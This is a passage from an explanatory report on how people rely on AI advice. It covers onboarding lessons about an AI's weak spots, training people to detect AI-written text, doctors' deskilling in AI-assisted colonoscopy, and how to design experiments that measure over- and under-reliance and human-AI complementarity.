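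One remedy is to train people on past cases with known outcomes, showing them the machine's prediction and explanation, then immediately the right answer. For fraud, the cases should include some payments that looked suspicious but turned out to be legitimate, or trainees will learn nothing about false alarms. A company could find such cases by approving a small random sample of low-value suspicious orders and tracking which ones prove fraudulent.

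### Lessons about the machine's weak spots

A trainer can also tell people directly where the machine tends to fail. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find these weak spots automatically. In their earlier work, participants had to describe the weak spots themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those who did made better decisions afterwards.

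The newer method looks for groups of similar cases in which people should change how much they rely on the machine. In the main test, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars.

1. A few people judge the photographs without the machine and then with it. The program records their answers and when they choose to use the machine's.
2. Another model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar photographs have similar numbers.
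3. The program searches for a region of neighbouring photographs where one instruction, either "use the machine" or "ignore it", would prevent the most mistakes.
4. It keeps the region if the gain is large enough, the region is neither too small nor too big, and the instruction suits enough of its photographs. Then it looks for another region.
5. A language model describes the region in words, using captions of photographs inside and outside it.

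The gain from a region in step 3 is

Σ (loss under people's present habits − loss under the instruction)

added up over the region's photographs. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of one, the gain is the number of extra right answers. For example, if people's present habits give 70 right answers on 100 photographs of snowy streets and the machine alone gives 85, the instruction to use the machine has a gain of 15. This differs from a list of the machine's errors, because the program ignores errors that people already catch.

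The description in step 5 goes through several drafts. After each draft, the program gives the language model two counterexamples, the photograph outside the region that best fits the description and the photograph inside the region that fits it worst. In one case, the first draft described highways at night in various kinds of weather. The captions did not mention that the roads were empty, because captions rarely describe what is absent. A counterexample of a busy city street led the model to add that the highways were uncongested.

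Each region then becomes a lesson. The learner judges one photograph and finds out whether they and the machine were right. They also see the description, the instruction, more examples, and how accurate people and the machine are in that region. Afterwards, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the photographs and on multiple-choice exam questions, where the machine was GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light test. Some saw the region's instruction on screen while they worked, and only some of these people had taken the lessons first.

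| Help | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (people alone) | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Machine's answer | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Machine's answer, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Machine's answer and instructions, after lessons | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Machine's answer and instructions, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| (Machine alone) | 79.0% | 72.9% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people who had them also worked faster. Everyone had already read a card listing the machine's accuracy on different kinds of photograph, such as 62% for those with one to four traffic lights, so the lessons helped more than the card alone.

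It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group had simpler lessons without descriptions. They judged photographs from regions found by a different method and were told the right answers. They were right 80.4% of the time, and the 2.2-point difference from the group with the full lessons is well within the margin of error. Practice with feedback may account for some of the benefit.

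The lessons had no effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons: the machine was so much better than people at these questions that the lessons could not make a difference, and GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so readers already had a reason to be careful. Instructions without lessons lowered accuracy by about five points, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction.

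There is other evidence that describing a machine's weak spots helps. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, told people how a model performed on particular groups of cases. Across three tasks with 225 participants, these descriptions helped people correct the model's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate.

### The machine's record on similar cases

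Lessons take time, and people may forget them. A screen can instead show how often the machine has been right on similar past cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people, who judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. They did ten practice cases, then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

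To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the machine would be wrong. A decision tree sorts profiles by a series of questions, for example about age and working hours, and groups those with the same answers. The screen showed the machine's accuracy for the profile's group next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Verdict | 79.0% |
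| Verdict and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Verdict, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Verdict and confidence | 82.5% |
| (Machine alone) | 80.0% |

Only the groups that saw the record on similar cases or the machine's confidence did significantly better than people without help. The group that saw the record did 2.5 points better than the group that saw only the verdict, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

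Telling people the machine's overall accuracy hardly helped. It did help in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, where the machine was far more accurate than its users. In this study, people and the machine were about equally accurate, and people needed to know which of the machine's verdicts to doubt.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents what is evidently the same experiment to physicians. It describes the machine's record on similar cases as especially valuable when the machine was wrong but confident. The detailed results from 2025 don't support this. The machine was wrong on eight of the 40 cases, and on four of those, both its confidence and its record were misleadingly high. People who saw either figure were more likely to accept these four wrong verdicts than people who saw only the verdict, and less likely to accept the wrong verdicts that came with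 low figures. The record seemed to mislead people slightly less than the confidence figure did, but the difference was not significant.

The reliability of a record on similar cases therefore depends on how well the cases are grouped. The decision tree could tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small groups also make the record less reliable. If the machine was right on 80% of 40 similar cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a designer should show the number of cases as well as the percentage.

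### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Feedback can also improve people's ability to detect something without a machine's help. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages and asked which one a person had written. Both passages continued the same text, one written by its human author and the other by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each participant judged 17 pairs. One randomly chosen group saw the right answer after every pair, and the other saw the answers only at the end.

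The group with immediate feedback was right 65.1% of the time, and the group without it 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a right answer rose about 5% per pair. At that rate, someone who started out right 55% of the time would be right about two thirds of the time after ten more pairs. The group without feedback did not improve significantly. Neither group received rules or explanations of what to look for.

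Feedback seems to have worked partly by making people rely less on readability. People tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was written by a human. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when that assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, they were only about three times as high.

Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, but people without feedback were least accurate when they were most certain, scoring below 50%. People with feedback did much better when they were certain. This matters for a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student, since teachers are most likely to act when they feel sure.

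Choosing between two passages is easier than judging one alone. By standard signal detection theory, the two results correspond to single-text accuracy of about 61% for trained people (d′ of 0.55) and 54% for untrained people (d′ of 0.19). Trained people would still add little to a good machine. If the machine had a d′ of 1.5 and its errors were unrelated to the person's, ideally combining their judgments would give 78.8% accuracy with a trained person and 77.5% with an untrained one.

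The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and all the AI text came from one model. Milička and colleagues did not test them again later or on text from another model, so the skill might fade over time or fail on text from other models. But a short practice session with recent examples would be easy to repeat.

### Losing skill while the machine helps

Working with a machine could also make people worse at doing the job without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

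Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). The centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

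They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the machine was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra workload might explain part of the fall. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

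The results when doctors used the machine make their loss of skill less convincing as the only explanation. They found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, compared with 28.4% before the machine arrived. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, and a similar gain here would have brought the rate to about 34%. Either the doctors had also become less careful when they had help, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the missing ones were probably less dangerous.

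Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and focused without the machine, which is closer to a change of habit than to forgetting. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when a machine marked growths for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing.

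A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more.

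| Doctors | Before | With machine | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The machine helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so the doctors had not measurably lost skill or learned from the machine.

The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the machine on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary drop in attention could have disappeared by the time Pedersen and colleagues took their measurements. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which might have hidden some harm.

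A hospital can check whether its doctors are losing skill by scheduling regular days without the machine and tracking what the doctors find. It will need to pool many doctors' results, because to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, it would need about 820 examinations before and 820 after, more than all 19 Polish doctors did in the three months before the machine arrived.

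## Testing whether the help worked

A hospital that tracks what its doctors find with and without a machine can tell whether their results changed, but not which part of the machine's help changed them. Machines often give several kinds of help at once, such as a verdict, a confidence figure and a heatmap. To separate their effects, researchers have to give different groups different help on the same cases and compare which mistakes each group makes.

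### The groups an experiment needs

Suppose a travel website is deciding what to show the moderators who look for fake hotel reviews. To test the options, it needs reviews with reliable labels, the machine's answer for each review, and several randomly formed groups of moderators.

| Group | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|
| People alone | Whether any of the help made people more accurate |
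| Machine alone | Whether the website would do better without moderators |
| People with the verdict only | How much of the gain an explanation is responsible for |
| People with the verdict and an explanation | Whether the explanation is worth showing |
| People with evidence or rules but no verdict | Whether people do just as well without an answer to copy |

The machine-alone comparison needs no participants, but it must use the same version of the machine on the same reviews. Studies often omit some of the comparisons in this list. Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment had no participants working without a machine, and Liu and colleagues' test of rules had no participants who saw a verdict.

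A further group could see the verdict with an explanation that carries no information, like the randomly highlighted words in Lai and Tan's hotel experiment. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, used Lai and Tan's data to estimate what each kind of explanation added to the verdict. Heatmaps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and random highlights raised it by 7. Without the random highlights, it would be easy to credit all 10 points to the content of the heatmap. (The margins of error overlap, so even the remaining three points are uncertain.)

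### Recording first and final answers

A moderator who agrees with a correct verdict may have known the answer already. To find out, the website can ask for an answer before the verdict appears and again afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the two answers to calculate two ratios:

share of errors corrected = (first answer wrong, machine right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, machine right)

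share of right answers kept = (first answer right, machine wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, machine wrong)

Each bracket stands for a number of cases. A low share of errors corrected indicates under-reliance, and a low share of right answers kept indicates over-reliance. Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start.

In an example with 100 reviews, the moderators alone are right on 65 and the machine alone is right on 80. The table assumes that no moderator changes an answer the machine agrees with.

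| Who was right at first | Reviews | Finally right, verdict only | Finally right, verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Only the machine | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the person | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 77 |

With the explanation, people correct 80% of their own errors, up from 60%, but keep only 20% of their right answers when the machine is wrong, down from 40%. Accuracy rises by three points, but people catch half as many of the machine's errors. The website gains five right answers and loses two, so the explanation is worth showing unless losing a right answer does more than two and a half times as much harm as gaining one does good. That could happen if the machine's errors include the most damaging fakes.

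An experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. People whose explanations included examples corrected more of their errors than people who saw only feature-based explanations, by an estimated 0.3 to 32.9 points. But they kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation, by an estimated 1.0 to 24.6 points. These intervals are too wide to show which effect was larger.

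Asking people to answer before they see the machine's advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many real jobs nobody decides before seeing the advice. In an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that they reanalysed, people who answered first followed the machine less and were less accurate than people who saw its advice immediately. Answering first is also one of the remedies for over-reliance that Buçinca and colleagues tested, so it can change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded both a first and a final answer. The website could check for distortion by showing one extra group the verdict straight away and comparing its final accuracy with that of the people who answered first.

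Without first answers, a study has to measure over-reliance and under-reliance from final answers alone, which can give quite different results. In the example, on the 80 reviews where the machine is right, moderators with the bare verdict corrected only 15 of their 25 errors, or 60%. Looking only at their final answers makes under-reliance look smaller, because they end up right on 70 of the 80, or 87.5%, including 55 they had judged correctly without help.

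### Following more and judging better

In this example, moderators can't tell the machine's right verdicts from its wrong ones, with or without the explanation, though the accuracy figures don't show this. With the bare verdict, moderators who disagree with the machine switch to its answer in 15 of the 25 cases where it is right and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong, which is 60% of each. With the explanation, they switch in 80% of each. The explanation helps only because the machine is right in most disagreements. Moderators who always followed it would score 80%.

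A quick check is to add the two ratios and subtract 100%. The result is zero when people follow right and wrong verdicts equally often, and 100% when they can always tell the two apart.

Two kinds of help can also produce the same accuracy through opposite behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with a machine that gets 70 out of 100 verdicts right. One group accepts 30 of the right verdicts and rejects the other 40, along with all 30 wrong ones. Another group accepts every verdict except ten right ones, so it misses all 30 errors. Both groups score 60%, but the first needs a reason to trust the machine more, while the second needs help noticing its mistakes.

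Schemmer and colleagues used their ratios to test whether highlighted words helped 199 people detect fake hotel reviews. The highlights raised the share of errors corrected from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). The share of right answers kept fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the drop was not significant (p = 0.54). They conclude that people did not simply follow the machine more, since that would also have significantly lowered the share of right answers kept.

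This reasoning is risky, because a fall that is not significant may still be real, and each of a person's ratios came from only about four reviews. A better test is whether the explanation changed people's response to right verdicts more than their response to wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* includes this test. Explanations there seemed to change only people's response to right advice, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.387).

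Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion has some further support. Between their first and final answers, people shown highlights gained 2.5 points of accuracy and people not shown them lost 1.6, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The highlights probably helped a little, but final accuracy was only 56.3%.

### Separating misplaced reliance from lost information

Once an experiment has shown that people fell short, the designer needs to know why. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the shortfall into two parts by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. For the moderators who saw the bare verdict, the calculation goes like this:

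1. The baseline is the better of the person and the machine alone, here 80%.
2. The benchmark is the accuracy of an ideal decision-maker who sees the review and both answers, and picks whichever answer is likelier to be right. This can be at most 90%, because on ten reviews both answers are wrong.
3. The moderators followed the machine in 21 of 35 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 21 times would choose 21 of the 25 reviews where it was right, and would score 55 + 21 + 10 = 86%.
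4. The four points between 90% and 86% are the reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too rarely or too often. The 12 points between 86% and the moderators' 74% are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong reviews.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where people followed the machine | 60% | 80% |
| Best accuracy possible at that rate | 86% | 87% |
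| Actual accuracy | 74% | 77% |
| Reliance loss | 4 points | 3 points |
| Discrimination loss | 12 points | 10 points |

Telling people how accurate the machine is might reduce the reliance loss. The larger loss will shrink only if people get a way to tell the machine's good verdicts from its bad ones.

The discrimination loss can fall even when people get no better at telling right verdicts from wrong. This happens in the example, where it falls from 12 points to 10 because the moderators with the explanation reject seven verdicts instead of 14, which leaves fewer chances to reject one by mistake. The benchmark of 90% may also be too high, because it counts the moderators' lucky guesses as knowledge. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. If nothing distinguishes the reviews where the machine is wrong,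 the best policy is always to follow it. The benchmark is then 80%, and both groups of moderators rely on the machine too little.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two experiments whose results had seemed opposite. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the workers' answers, so it was a poor place to look for complementarity. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions, the teams that achieved complementarity still fell far short of the benchmark. People followed the machine somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust it less would therefore have done little good.

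A related method measures how much useful information people's answers contain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a piece of information as the improvement an ideal decision-maker could get from it. Applying this to the deepfake experiment by Groh and colleagues, they found that the machine's predictions contained about 65% of the available value and unaided people's answers about 15%. People who had seen the predictions gave answers containing only about 30%, so they failed to use much of the information in the predictions.

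The method can also show which signs people underuse. Unaided viewers made too little use of flickering in a face, for example, and *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) found that showing them the machine's prediction did not necessarily help them use such signs better. A designer could point out the flicker instead.

Some of this analysis is possible before anyone builds the explanation into a product. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that an explanation gives an ideal reader no new information, because the program calculates it from the case and the verdict, which the reader already has. It can only help people extract something they would otherwise miss. Guo and colleagues suggest collecting unaided answers first and checking whether the explanations contain useful information that those answers lack. Most of the explanations for Bansal and colleagues' beer and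 book reviews contained almost none, so this check would have predicted the disappointing result.

### When the test has too many targets

Researchers often test people on equal numbers of targets and non-targets, because a realistic mix would contain too few targets to measure how well people detect them. The resulting accuracy can be badly misleading.

Suppose radiologists read a set of scans, half of which show a tumour. Without help, they find 70% of the tumours and raise a false alarm on 20% of the clear scans. With the machine's marks, they find 90% and raise a false alarm on 30%. Their accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, so the marks appear to help.

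In the hospital, perhaps one scan in 100 shows a tumour. The table applies the same rates to 10,000 scans. Its last row shows what the radiologists could achieve if they kept the sensitivity they had with the marks but went back to their old false-alarm rate.

| | Tumours found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 1,980 | 79.9% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
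| Marks | 90 | 2,970 | 70.2% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Marks, old false-alarm rate | 83 | 1,980 | 80.0% | 1.81 | −0.06 |

The five-point gain in accuracy has become a loss of nearly ten points, although the radiologists behave exactly as they did in the test. Dropping the marks because of this loss could also be a mistake, since they improve sensitivity, meaning that the radiologists are better at telling tumours from clear scans. The radiologists have also become more willing to report a tumour, and because so many scans are clear, the result is 990 extra false alarms for 20 extra tumours found. If the hospital can persuade them to require more evidence before reporting a tumour, they could find 13 extra tumours with no extra false alarms.

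Researchers should report sensitivity and criterion separately, along with the rates of hits and false alarms, so that readers can recalculate the result for a different base rate. The recalculated result is only a forecast, because people may change their criterion when they rarely see a target. A smaller trial at the real base rate would show whether they do.

The share of machine errors can be just as artificial. Schemmer and colleagues' machine was normally right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the test reviews so that it was wrong on half. This gave them enough errors to study, but it also made following the machine right only half the time. If the ratios they measured held at the machine's normal accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to people's, final accuracy would be about 64% with the bare verdict and 67% with highlights. Both are about 20 points below the accuracy of the machine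 alone, a shortfall hidden by the artificial mix.

### Why many experiments settle little

A machine that is right 95% of the time makes about two errors in 40 cases, too few to show much about how people respond to its errors. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this, because they would all judge the same two errors. Researchers need to use more cases, or deliberately include extra errors and correct for them when calculating overall accuracy. With the extra errors, participants who learn the right answers as they go will also learn that the machine is unusually inaccurate, and may trust it less than they would at work.

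An experiment also needs enough judgements. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 74% to 77% in the example of the 100 reviews, it would need about 3,200 independent judgements in each group. To detect the fall from 40% to 20% in how often people kept a right answer when the machine was wrong, it would need about 80 such cases in each group. Those cases make up one in ten judgements, so each group would need about 800 judgements in total. The real numbers would be higher, because judgements by the same person are not independent. If a test has far too little power, like the one of confidence routing by Xu and colleagues, finding no effect is only weak evidence that there is none.

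Small tests can also produce complementarity by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a machine that is right on seven of ten cases and a person who accepts seven of its verdicts at random and rejects the other three. The person has an 18.3% chance of beating the machine. Using more cases does not always remove the problem. If a machine is right on 60 of 100 cases and a person rejects five verdicts at random, the chance is 31.4%, because only three of the five rejections need to be correct. A report that a team beat its machine should therefore state the size of the gain and its margin of error.

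Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for counting the decisions people make. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the machine did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the machine less. A company that chose the design with the highest trust score might therefore remove the evidence that its users checked.

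Most experiments also take place in a single session, so researchers learn little about what people learn or forget over months. Researchers seldom test experts, and they often use unrealistic machines. Seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated machine. An organisation can avoid several of these faults by testing its own staff on its own cases, and repeating the test after a few months and whenever the machine changes.

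### Whether complementarity is the right goal

Many researchers think a team of a person and a machine should achieve complementarity, meaning that it does better than either alone. Comparing the team only with unaided people would not show whether it does worse than the machine alone. People also cannot achieve complementarity just by copying the machine, so a reliable gain over both is evidence that each contributes something.

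Ferrario and colleagues also treat complementarity, when a doctor and a machine together do better than either would alone, as one sign that a way of working is reliable. A patient or a regulator usually cannot check a single diagnosis, but may reasonably put more confidence in a team that has regularly achieved this. Other signs include tests under realistic conditions, staff training and monitoring after the system is in use.

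Ferrario and colleagues argue against judging the help only by complementarity, which means that the person and machine together do better than either alone. Complementarity is measured on past cases with known answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to accept the machine's answer in a new case, and it may disappear when the machine is updated or the cases change. Results can improve overall while getting worse for some groups of patients. Complementarity is also not necessary for reliability. A doctor who always follows a machine that is never wrong is part of a reliable process, even though the two together cannot outperform the machine.

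The standard also does not account for the work needed to achieve the gain. Suppose a machine is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and a moderator who spends two minutes on each raises that to 81. The team has achieved complementarity, but the moderator has spent more than three hours to get one extra right answer. Ferrario and colleagues propose reporting the size of the gain together with the time, effort and training it takes, which they call efficient complementarity.

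The right comparison depends on whether the machine may decide alone. If the website may remove reviews automatically, it should question having moderators read all of them, since moderators reach 77% with the explanation and the machine alone reaches 80%. If a person has to decide, the 77% should be compared with the 65% that moderators reach alone and the 74% they reach when they see only the machine's verdict.
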